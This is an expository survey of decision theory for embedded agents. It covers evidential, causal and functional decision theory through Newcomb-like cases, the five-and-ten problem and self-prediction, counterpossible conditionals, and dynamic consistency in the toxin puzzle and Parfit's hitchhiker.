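Medical cases are the standard test of evidential decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but an inborn lesion causes both cancer and smoking. Suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, and that 80% of smokers have the lesion but only 20% of non-smokers do. If cancer counts as −100 and the pleasure of smoking as 10, then under evidential decision theory the expected value of smoking is −70 and that of abstaining is −20, so the theory recommends abstaining. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because abstaining cannot remove the lesion and only loses the agent the pleasure.

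Ellery Eells replied on behalf of evidential decision theory with the "tickle defence". The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent that notices this desire, the "tickle", already has evidence that it may have the lesion. Among people with the same desire, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than non-smokers, so evidential decision theory lets the agent smoke. Eells thought the same reasoning applied to Newcomb's problem, because the agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the forecast. Once the agent knows its beliefs and desires, its choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast, so it should take both boxes.

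This defence requires a lot of self-knowledge. Paul Horwich objected that an agent might know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they lead to its choice. Simon Huttegger, who worked out a version of the reconciliation in 2023, noted that it can fail when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Embedded agents will often be in that position. If a predictor has already run the agent's program, it knows the output while the agent is still computing it, so the choice remains informative about the prediction until the agent makes it.

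Levinstein and Soares give a case that they think the tickle defence cannot answer. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. Yet people who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't. Their willingness to pay only affects whether they get the letter when they have termites or when they don't. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) accept Lewis's charge about managing the news but argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't establish it, because other theories also recommend taking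 one box there.

### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theory also has trouble when an agent's choice is evidence that another choice would have been better. Gibbard and Harper discussed a man in Damascus who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he survives if Death goes to the city he isn't in. Death chose a city yesterday, using a forecast that is almost never wrong. In Levinstein and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1.

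Let $p$ be the man's credence that he will stay, which is also his credence that Death is in Damascus. The causal formula gives

$$U(\text{stay})=1000(1-p),\qquad U(\text{flee})=1000p-1.$$

At $p=0.9$, staying is worth 100 and fleeing is worth 899, so the theory implies that he should flee. But as he becomes more confident that he will flee, he also becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, until the theory implies that he should stay instead.

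Richard Jeffrey suggested that agents should make only ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still has the highest expected utility according to the credences the agent would have after finally deciding on it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable but taking one is not, because an agent that had settled on one box would be nearly sure of the million and would expect to gain another $1,000 by taking both. Jeffrey hoped that this requirement would bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory, but later conceded that it doesn't always do so. In the Damascus case, neither city is ratifiable. The man has a ratifiable option if he can toss a coin that Death cannot predict, just as players in game theory can randomise to reach a Nash equilibrium.

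Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent begins with credences about its own acts, which some philosophers say it cannot have while choosing. It calculates the expected utilities, moves some credence towards the act that looks better, and calculates again. It must move gradually, because if it jumped to certainty each time it would alternate between the cities forever. The process stops at a fixed point where both acts look equally good, so $1000(1-p)=1000p-1$ and $p=0.5005$. Joyce holds that either act is then permissible. Frank Arntzenius holds that the theory settles only what the agent should believe at that point. Whichever city the man chooses, he will wish he had chosen the other. Arntzenius counts this regret against the act, while Joyce does not.

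Levinstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because the man sometimes pays a dollar to flee and dies anyway. At the fixed point each city appears to be worth 499.5, although he knows that he will die in whichever one he chooses. In Arif Ahmed's sharper version of the complaint, fleeing is free and a stranger offers to sell the man a truly random coin for $1. Without the coin he is certain to die, and with it he has an even chance of surviving, so buying it seems obviously right. But the causal values of staying and fleeing add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more. The coin is worth only 499, so he turns it down.

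Schwarz says most defenders of causal decision theory would deny that it gets such cases wrong. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory but Ahmed's examples support evidential decision theory, and concludes that a new theory is needed to get both right.

### Egan's cases

In 2007 Andy Egan argued that causal decision theory can recommend an act even when choosing it is evidence that it will turn out badly. In one example, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without psychopaths, but you very much want to live, and you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Before deciding, you think you are probably not a psychopath, so causal decision theory seems to recommend pressing it.

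Joyce gives numbers for a similar case, in which you must decide whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% would shoot, and they always miss. Of the rest, 10% would shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10 and holding fire 0. At the 20% base rate, shooting is worth $0.2(-30)+0.8(10)=2$, so it looks better than holding fire. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so if you were certain you would shoot, shooting would be worth about −16.7.

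Holding fire isn't ratifiable either. If you were sure you would hold fire, your credence in the lesion would fall to 1/19, and shooting would look worth about 7.9. Skyrms's kind of deliberation leaves you about 32% confident that you will shoot. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should end in a decision.

Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett proposed measuring how far each option falls short of being ratifiable. With two options $A$ and $B$, the score for $A$ is its expected utility minus that of $B$, both calculated as if the agent were certain it would choose $A$. For the tyrant, shooting scores −16.7 and holding fire −7.9, so the agent should hold fire. In Damascus, staying scores −999 and fleeing −1,001, so the man should stay. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores 1,000 and taking one scores −1,000. The measure gives the popular answer in the unstable cases while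 also favoring both boxes in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Spencer has found cases where it forbids the option with the better prospects, and Spencer and Rhys Borchert argued in 2024 that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Most of these objections rest on intuitions about strange cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a case in which an agent volunteers to lose money. They wanted the loss to be voluntary because any theory does badly in a world that rewards the followers of a rival theory.

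A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and such predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. An evidential decision theorist buys neither box. A causal decision theorist reasons that at least one box must contain money, since the seller would not have predicted that the buyer would take both. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, which makes it worth at least $1.50, so the causal decision theorist buys it for $1.

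Oesterheld and Conitzer then turned this expected loss into a certain one. On Sunday the seller makes her prediction, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees buying a box on Tuesday and losing 25 cents on average, and so pays the 20 cents, even though refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

Being hard to predict would not by itself protect a causal decision theorist, because the seller only has to be right more than half the time. If she is right 60% of the time and puts in $2.25 instead of $3, the buyer still values at least one box at $1.12 or more, and she pays out only 90 cents on average. If the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its code, she can predict it perfectly. If the buyer can toss a random coin, she can empty the boxes whenever she sees the toss. Requiring a ratifiable decision doesn't help either, because a buyer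 certain of declining would believe that both boxes were full and would want one.

Another defence is that it can be reasonable to change one's mind over time. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit to taking one box, but afterwards it would take both. It changes its mind because the commitment can no longer affect what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. An agent that stuck to the plan it preferred on Monday would save the 20 cents, but it would still buy a box if Tuesday's sale were the only offer.

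One repair they describe that works is for the buyer to use several probability functions instead of one, and judge each option by the function that gives it the lowest expected payoff. Each box is probably empty under at least one function, so the buyer declines both. The same agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better under every function. The repair requires giving up the single probability function that Savage derived from an agent's preferences.

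### Exact copies

The prisoner's dilemma between copies is the case closest to a program's situation. Police hold an agent and its exact copy in separate cells. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Each cares only about its own sentence. As Lewis observed, this is Newcomb's problem again, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. Evidential decision theory recommends silence, because the copy can be expected to choose the same way and one year is better than five. Causal decision theory recommends confessing, because that shortens the agent's sentence whatever the copy does.

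Judea Pearl's causal models show what this reasoning assumes. A model consists of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the act's variable to some value, deletes every arrow leading into it, and updates only the variables downstream. This operation is written $do(a)$, and many versions of causal decision theory use $P(s\mid do(a))$ for the probability that $s$ would hold if the agent did $a$. The method handles the smoking lesion problem well because it deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking, which leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged.

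Cutting the arrow into an agent's act assumes that nothing in its environment runs its program. This holds for a dualistic agent but not for one with exact copies. If the copies are deterministic and receive the same input, they must act alike. But cutting the arrow into the agent's act while keeping the arrow into its copy's act allows outcomes in which one confesses and the other stays silent. The argument for confessing depends on these outcomes, because it compares confessing and staying silent while holding the copy's act fixed.

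Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists have to imagine anything impossible. On his view, an agent who considers staying silent is considering a situation in which its own decision procedure yields silence, and several detailed versions of the theory work this way. This supposition is consistent, but if the other prisoner's confession stays fixed, the two no longer run the same procedure, so the agent is evaluating silence in a world where it has no exact copy. A causal decision theorist can accept that consequence, since nothing the agent does can affect the other prisoner's choice. Wolfgang Spohn, by contrast, built a causal model that separates making a decision from carrying it out, and argued that under this model causal decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

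### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed moving the cut. The agent imagines changing the output of its decision algorithm, and the change carries over to everything that depends on that output, including copies and accurate forecasts. Levinstein and Soares write the formula as

$$U_{\text{functional}}(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid do(\text{my algorithm outputs }a))\,u(a,s).$$

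An agent following functional decision theory stays silent when its copy is in the other cell, because it reasons that if its algorithm produced silence, so would the copy's. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. It refuses to pay when the termite letter arrives, because whether there are termites doesn't depend on its algorithm. It also doesn't treat every forecast as depending on its algorithm. If a predictor looked only at eye colour, and 99% of blue-eyed people took both boxes, a blue-eyed agent would take both as well.

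| Problem | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Abstain, without the tickle defence | Smoke | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | No stable advice | Stay |
| Exact copies | Stay silent | Confess | Stay silent |

Levinstein and Soares rest their case mainly on a version of Death in Damascus with a third destination, Mount Olympus, rather than on Newcomb's problem, where intuitions divide. Surviving is worth $1,000 and dying $0, but climbing Olympus costs $1,001. Anyone who dies there talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501, so dying on Olympus has a net value of $500 and surviving there −$1. Wherever Death is, at least one city beats Olympus by at least $500, and both do if Death is on Olympus.

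Even choosing the city where Death is waiting yields 1 more than climbing. Every standard version of causal decision theory therefore rules out the climb. But Death always predicts correctly, so agents who climb get 500 and those who choose a city get 0. An agent following functional decision theory climbs.

### Objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz's main objection concerns agents that already know what situation they are in. Suppose a blackmailer threatens you with ruin unless you pay $1, and you will never face such a threat again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz replies that you have already received the threat, so you can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

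He also questions the claim that followers of functional decision theory do better. They may do better over a lifetime, because they face fewer threats, but once a threat arrives they do worse. In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends having children despite the misery.

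Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. If each prisoner cared as much about its copy's sentence as its own, silence would never be worse than confessing and would sometimes be much better, even under causal decision theory. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise in a world like ours. Software could easily face them, however.

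William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a harsher example. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left one, which will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, because if your algorithm produced "left", the simulation would have done so too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill argues that an agent certain of what each act will bring should simply take the best outcome. Someone choosing a policy before the simulation ran would prefer "left", which saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. So the disagreement is partly about whether an agent should keep to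 a policy after learning that it has gone wrong.

MacAskill's other objections concern which forecasts depend on an agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English both, a predictor might predict from nationality, without running anything like the agent's program. Functional decision theory would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, although the usual case for taking one never depended on the predictor's method. There may also be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. It computes the same sums as ours if the sign means "positive" there, and different ones if it means "negative".

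The theory also needs an account of impossible suppositions. An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a falsehood, so, as Schwarz points out, the agent could conclude that the opaque box contains a round square. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that they have no full theory of such suppositions.

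Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most people don't face this difficulty. Someone who doesn't know which algorithm they run can suppose "my algorithm recommends one box" without contradiction, since they might have run a different algorithm. The difficulty is serious for an agent that is certain of its own source code, as an artificial agent might be. Kocurek thinks it can be solved even then, and surveys several approaches, including causal models with variables for mathematical facts. Researchers have methods for discovering causal structure from data, but none yet for working out what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't give. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn, by ordinary machine learning, which assumptions about these consequences serve them best in typical situations.

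## Can an agent predict its own choice while it is choosing?

An agent may be able to work out what it will choose before it has finished choosing, as an outsider with a copy of its program might. Demski and Garrabrant show how that knowledge can lead the agent to get even an easy decision wrong. In their example, the agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money.

### The five-and-ten problem

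A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program is certain which bill it will take. If it is certain it will take the $5 bill, it assigns probability zero to taking the $10 bill. Calculating the expected value of taking the $10 bill then requires dividing by zero, so the agent cannot use that calculation to discover its mistake.

An agent that reasons by proof gets a definite answer, but that answer can be wrong. Below, `A` is the agent's program and `U` is the universe's program, which pays out whatever the agent takes. A standard programming trick lets each program refer to the other's code.

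```
A():  search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
          "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)",
          with x and y each equal to 0, 5 or 10
      if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5,  return 5
```

If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent always takes the $5 bill, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

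Let $P$ be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Suppose $P$ is provable. Then the agent eventually finds a proof and returns 5, because 5 is greater than 0. The universe also returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent did not return 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

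Every step is valid. The system also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the text of `U` alone, and the two statements are compatible because the agent never returns 10. A longer search doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example slightly by making $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. An agent without this bias would look for any proof of what the two acts pay, shortest proofs first, and take the better bill. It would choose correctly here because `U` is so simple. But if we replace `U` with a more complicated program that does the same thing, the legitimate proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly grows, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

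### Uncertainty and forced exploration

Real hardware can fail, so a real agent should never be certain what it will do. This makes the division possible, but the result may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because it would then be insane. Similarly, an agent choosing between the two bills might give credence 1/1000 to taking the $10, and think that in nine out of ten such cases a fault would also make it tear up the bill. It then expects taking the $10 to yield $1 on average, so it prefers the $5. A proof-based agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can also go through the whole spurious argument within that 95%.

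Another fix is to make the agent take each action occasionally, so that it learns what each one leads to. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure which action it will take should take a different one.

For an agent that reasons by proof, the rule becomes "if you can prove that you won't take a bill, take it". This blocks the spurious proof that taking the $10 bill pays nothing. The agent can prove from the text of `U` that taking the bill pays $10, so the spurious proof would let it also prove that it doesn't take the bill. The rule would then make the agent take the bill, and its proof system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths and the search is long enough to find the second proof,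 the agent can't find a spurious one.

Exploration still gives the wrong answer when other people respond to what the agent is like. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. If it steals only during rare random exploration, the theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. The agent would then learn that stealing benefits it. But if its policy were to steal, it would never get the job. The same error arises in any Newcomb-like problem, because exploration only shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably.

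### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

These repairs all try to stop an agent from being too sure of its own act. Some philosophers go further and argue that an agent in the middle of choosing should have no credence at all about what it will choose. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977. Isaac Levi also defended it, under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a strong thesis, which rules out every such credence, from a weak one, which rules out only credences of 0 and 1. Levi applies the ban only to the choice the agent is currently making, so a person can still estimate how likely she is to go running next week.

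Without credences about its acts, an agent cannot calculate $P(B\mid A)$ as a ratio. But Frank Ramsey held in 1929 that someone can have a degree of belief in $B$ given $A$ without having any degree of belief in $A$. If conditional credences are basic, evidential decision theory can do without credences about acts, and there is no division by zero. The five-and-ten problem remains, because nothing yet determines what the agent should expect given that it takes the $10.

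The main argument for the strong thesis concerns betting. Ramsey measured credences by the gambles people accept. Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains has credence 0.7 in rain. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show why this method fails for an agent's own current choice. Suppose gamble $A$ wins $6 if it rains and loses $4 if it doesn't, so it is worth $1 to an agent with credence 1/2 in rain. A second gamble, $B$, wins $3 if the agent accepts $A$ and loses $2 if it declines $A$.

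| | Accept $B$ | Decline $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept $A$ | 3 + 1 = $4 | $1 |
| Decline $A$ | −$2 | $0 |

The agent should accept both $A$ and $B$. The table doesn't include its credence that it will accept $A$, because $B$ only adds a prize to one act and a fine to the other. An observer who sees the agent accept $B$ can infer that it wants money, but not how likely it thought it was to accept $A$.

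Spohn made the same point in terms of odds. Suppose a woman would perform an act for any extra gain above $4. She would pay $10 for a bet that returns $15 if she performs it, since she would gain $5. She would not pay $4 for a bet that returns $6, since she would gain only $2. Both bets have the same odds, so no single betting rate describes her attitude to the act.

Levi's version of the argument, restated in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), starts with an agent that prefers act $a$ to act $b$. The agent can choose $a$ and bet on $a$ at the same time, so it loses nothing by paying any price up to the full prize for the bet. Its betting rate for $a$ is therefore 1. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will choose $a$. Levi holds that nobody can treat an act as an option while being certain of not performing it, so $b$ is no longer an option. Principles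 of rational choice would then never rule anything out, because the only options left would be the ones they permit.

### Credences without bets

Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberator has no betting rates for her options, but denies that she therefore has no credences about them. Offering a bet can change the probability of the event it concerns. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) gives the example of his confidence that he will fall asleep tonight. If someone offered him a million dollars for doing so, he would expect to lie awake in a panic, but we wouldn't conclude that he had no credence about sleeping before the offer.

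The betting argument may also rule out credences about future choices, which Levi allows. A large enough bet on what you will do next week gives you a reason to do it, so it changes the probability of that act too. Rabinowicz describes an offer that avoids this problem. The agent must decide whether to trade a bet on its own act at a fixed price, with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell. If it is cautious enough to judge the deal by its worse side, it accepts only when the price matches its credence. The deal gives it no extra motive to act either way. Rabinowicz concedes that an agent is very rarely this uncertain about which side it will take.

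Hájek's reply to Levi matters most for embedded agents. An agent can be certain that it will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. While it deliberates to find out, the inferior options remain possible as far as it knows. Levi's argument works only if the agent sees at once which option is best, and such an agent has no need to deliberate. Embedded agents are not logically omniscient, so they will often be unsure for a while which option they will choose, and during that time they could assign each option a probability.

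Banning the number would be costly, because credences about other things can determine it. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time whatever the agent does. If the agent has credence 0.7 that the million is in the box, its credence $x$ that it will take one box must satisfy

$$0.99x+0.01(1-x)=0.7,$$

which makes $x$ about 0.704. To have no credence about its choice, the agent must have none about the money either. Levi accepts this and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Hájek thinks it counts against the ban, and points out that someone whose twin always chooses as he does could have no credence about what the twin will do. An agent surrounded by copies and predictors would have to give up its opinions about much of its environment.

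Levi later allowed that an agent could have credences about its options, provided it didn't use them to compute expected values. He called such credences a "useless epiphenomenon". Rabinowicz thinks they help an agent save effort, because it can give little thought to options that look unattractive and that it thinks it is unlikely to choose. He also thinks shifting credences explain why the man in Death in Damascus keeps changing his mind.

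In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova (2016) adds a harder case from Berislav Marušić. Someone who has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions is deciding whether to train for a marathon. If she treats that figure like a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery, she overlooks that keeping this resolution is up to her. But if she ignores the figure, she may pick a training plan that is bound to fail. Vavova concludes that deliberation changes the role of such evidence without making it irrelevant. She leaves open how to express this in credences.

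### How much of the dispute is verbal?

James Joyce defended credences about one's own acts against Levi, but he agrees with Levi that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". On his account, a deliberator's confidence that she will decide on an act rises as the act comes to look better, and she has decided once she is certain. Her confidence needs no prior evidence because being sure that she will decide on the act brings the decision about. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce infers that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do, which he calls the evidential autonomy thesis.

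Liu and Price argue in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) that Joyce and his opponents hardly disagree. Ramsey distinguished discovering that something is true from making it true, and thought that choosing was making it true. What Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief, Ramsey would call an intention. Both accept that while an agent is choosing, evidence about her past doesn't settle what she will do. Liu and Price trace this agreement to an idea of the philosopher Richard Moran's. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider the weather, not your own psychology. In the same way, you normally answer "what will I do?" by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a guest house asking whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order it. While you are deciding, the two questions are the same.

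They also describe two machines that make random choices. One tosses an internal coin and can assign credence 1/2 to each result while the coin is in the air. The other unplugs its own processor and tosses that, so it has no credences until the processor is back in place. Whether a machine has a gap in its credences while choosing therefore depends on its design. A phone might also predict its owner's choice while she deliberates, and whether the agent then has a credence about the choice depends on whether we count the phone as part of the agent.

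If that is right, the designer of an embedded agent can decide whether to store a forecast of its choice, and it matters little whether anyone calls the forecast a credence. The five-and-ten problem is more than a dispute over terms. The agent relies on a conditional about the $10 bill that is provable only because the agent takes the $5. It never treats the likelihood of taking the $5 as a reason to take it. Evidential autonomy would therefore help only if the agent also set aside everything it had derived from facts about its own choice.

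### Telling the chooser

In 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay considered what happens when somebody else predicts an agent's choice and tells the agent. Suppose that physics is deterministic, and that a scientist with a complete description of your brain predicts that you will choose tea. Onlookers would be right to believe the prediction. But if you believed it too, your brain would be in a different state from the one described, and the prediction might no longer hold. The scientist could look for a prediction that would stay correct if you believed it. Even then, MacKay argued, you would make no mistake by disbelieving it, because the scientist calculated it on the assumption that you would believe it. So even if your choice is fully determined, there is no prediction of it that you must accept whether or not you already believe it.

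Amanda Askell's blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* turns this into a problem about programs. In its example, a machine predicts people's choices with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob does the opposite of whatever he is told he will probably do, so any forecast the researchers show him will be wrong. No program can correctly predict every program that can consult it, for much the same reason that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Bob's rule resembles the exploration rule that keeps a proof-based agent from proving what it will do.

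Demski and Garrabrant note that with a less rebellious agent, several forecasts might each come true if announced, so whoever chooses which one to announce also chooses what the agent does. The agent can protect itself by deciding in advance how it will respond to each forecast.

### What would happen if I took the other bill?

An agent that provably takes the $5 still needs to know how much it would have received by taking the $10. For this agent, "if I took the $10" is an impossible supposition, like those functional decision theory needs.

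Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the standard account of such conditionals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. To assess "if $X$ were so, $Y$ would be", we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which $X$ is true, and check whether $Y$ is true there. If $X$ is impossible, there are no such worlds. Lewis counted the conditional as true in that case, and Stalnaker evaluated it at an absurd world where everything is true. So if taking the $10 is impossible, "if I took the $10, I would get $10" and "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" are both true. An agent that acts on the first true conditional it finds could take either bill. The logician's "if", which the account was meant to improve on, gives the same result here because it is true whenever its condition is false.

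Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997 to add impossible worlds, in which contradictions or false mathematics can hold without every other statement being true too. In one of his examples, it seems true that sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, and false that they would have cared. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago defended impossible worlds at length in a 2019 book. With such worlds available, the agent can get the right answer. Among the worlds where `A` returns 10, there are some where `U` follows its program and pays $10, and others where it pays nothing. The first kind seem closer to reality, because they leave `U` as it is.

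But the agent needs a rule for measuring closeness. Nolan suggested that every possible world is closer than every impossible one, but that doesn't rank the impossible ones against each other. A designer could specify that the text of `U` stays fixed while the output of `A` varies. That would solve the five-and-ten problem, but only by telling the agent what depends on its choice. If `U` contained a copy of `A`, the designer would also have to say whether the copy's output changes in the closest world. Impossible worlds can represent either answer, so they don't settle the dispute between causal and functional decision theory.

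Timothy Williamson defends the standard account. Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one, $p$. If there were, $p!+1$ would be prime, because no number from 2 to $p$ divides it. But if there were, $p!+1$ would also not be prime, because it is larger than $p$. The proof works only if both conditionals are true. Williamson attributes our sense that some conditionals with an impossible "if" part are false to a mental shortcut. Once we accept "if $X$, then $Y$", we reject "if $X$, then not $Y$", which works only when $X$ is possible. A believer in impossible worlds can reply that the proof requires only these two conditionals to be true, not every conditional about a largest prime.

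If Williamson is right, the statement that the $10 bill would pay nothing is true but useless, and the agent should instead ask something else, such as what `U` would pay if `A` were replaced by a program that returns 10. Such a replacement is possible, and on the standard account the answer is $10. People outside the problem probably reason this way, since they can imagine swapping one agent for another. Demski and Garrabrant reply that anyone who can do this has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they consider most of the problem. The division is easy here because `A` is a separate program with a name. An agent whose code also runs elsewhere would have to decide how many of the copies to replace.

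## Should an agent keep to a plan that its later self would rather drop?

Deciding in advance how to respond to a forecast protects an agent only if it keeps to that decision once the forecast arrives, and by then it may not want to. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it now prefers to do one thing in some future situation but would prefer something else when it gets there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the wider problem that a series of choices can serve an agent badly even though each choice seems well suited to the agent's concerns.

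If a textbook expected utility maximiser has fixed goals and forgets nothing, and nobody predicts its choices, the plan that looks best to it at the start still looks best at every later step. But an embedded agent's goals may change, its memory is limited, and others can read its code.

### Where plans unravel

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose tastes change only because time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. It can have 50 in ten days or 80 in eleven. Today these are worth about 4.5 and 6.7, so it plans to wait for the 80. On the tenth day they are worth 50 and 40, so it takes the 50. Strotz showed that an agent whose discounting depends only on the delay avoids such reversals only if it discounts at the same rate for every day of delay. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation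 of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, credit him with a way of analysing these cases that treats the agent as a series of selves who each control one choice and whose plans form an equilibrium.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government can be dynamically inconsistent even if its preferences never change. Suppose it wants nobody to build on a flood plain, and announces that it will build no dams there. If people build houses anyway, its best policy is then to build dams to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. The government would do better if it could not change its mind.

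### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive agent picks the plan with the best outcome without considering whether it will later abandon that plan. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which means it predicts its own later choices, starting from the last and working backwards, and picks the best plan that it would carry out. In a 1990 book the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently if it had never made the plan.

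Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) separates the three. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of pain. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you later drink the toxin.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument that you can't win the money. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have it or not, so you will have no good reason to drink the toxin and a strong reason not to. You know this tonight, and you can't intend to do something you believe will be plainly irrational, so you can't intend to drink it.

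Derek Parfit described a more urgent case in 1984. You are stranded in the desert without money, and the only passing driver will take you to town if she believes you will pay her $100 when you get there. She can tell whether you will. Once in town, you would gain nothing by paying.

| | Toxin puzzle | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Intends to drink, gets the million, doesn't drink | Intends to pay, but the driver foresees that it won't and leaves |
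| Sophisticated | Cannot form the intention, gets nothing | Knows it won't pay, and so does the driver, who leaves |
| Resolute | Gets the million and drinks | Gets to town and pays |

A naive agent, which doesn't foresee that it will drop its plan, does best in the toxin puzzle because the scanner detects only its present intention. It can sincerely intend to drink the toxin, win the money, and then not drink. The same agent dies in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the driver predicts whether it will actually pay him and leaves it behind. Anyone who can run an agent's program in advance can predict its acts as the driver does.

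David Gauthier argued that keeping to the plan is rational in both cases. In 1994 he proposed that an agent should continue with a plan as long as this leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day of pain are better than neither. Paying the driver also passes, but carrying out a failed threat does not. If you threaten to harm both yourself and someone else unless he gives in, and he refuses, doing the harm leaves you worse off than if you had never made the threat.

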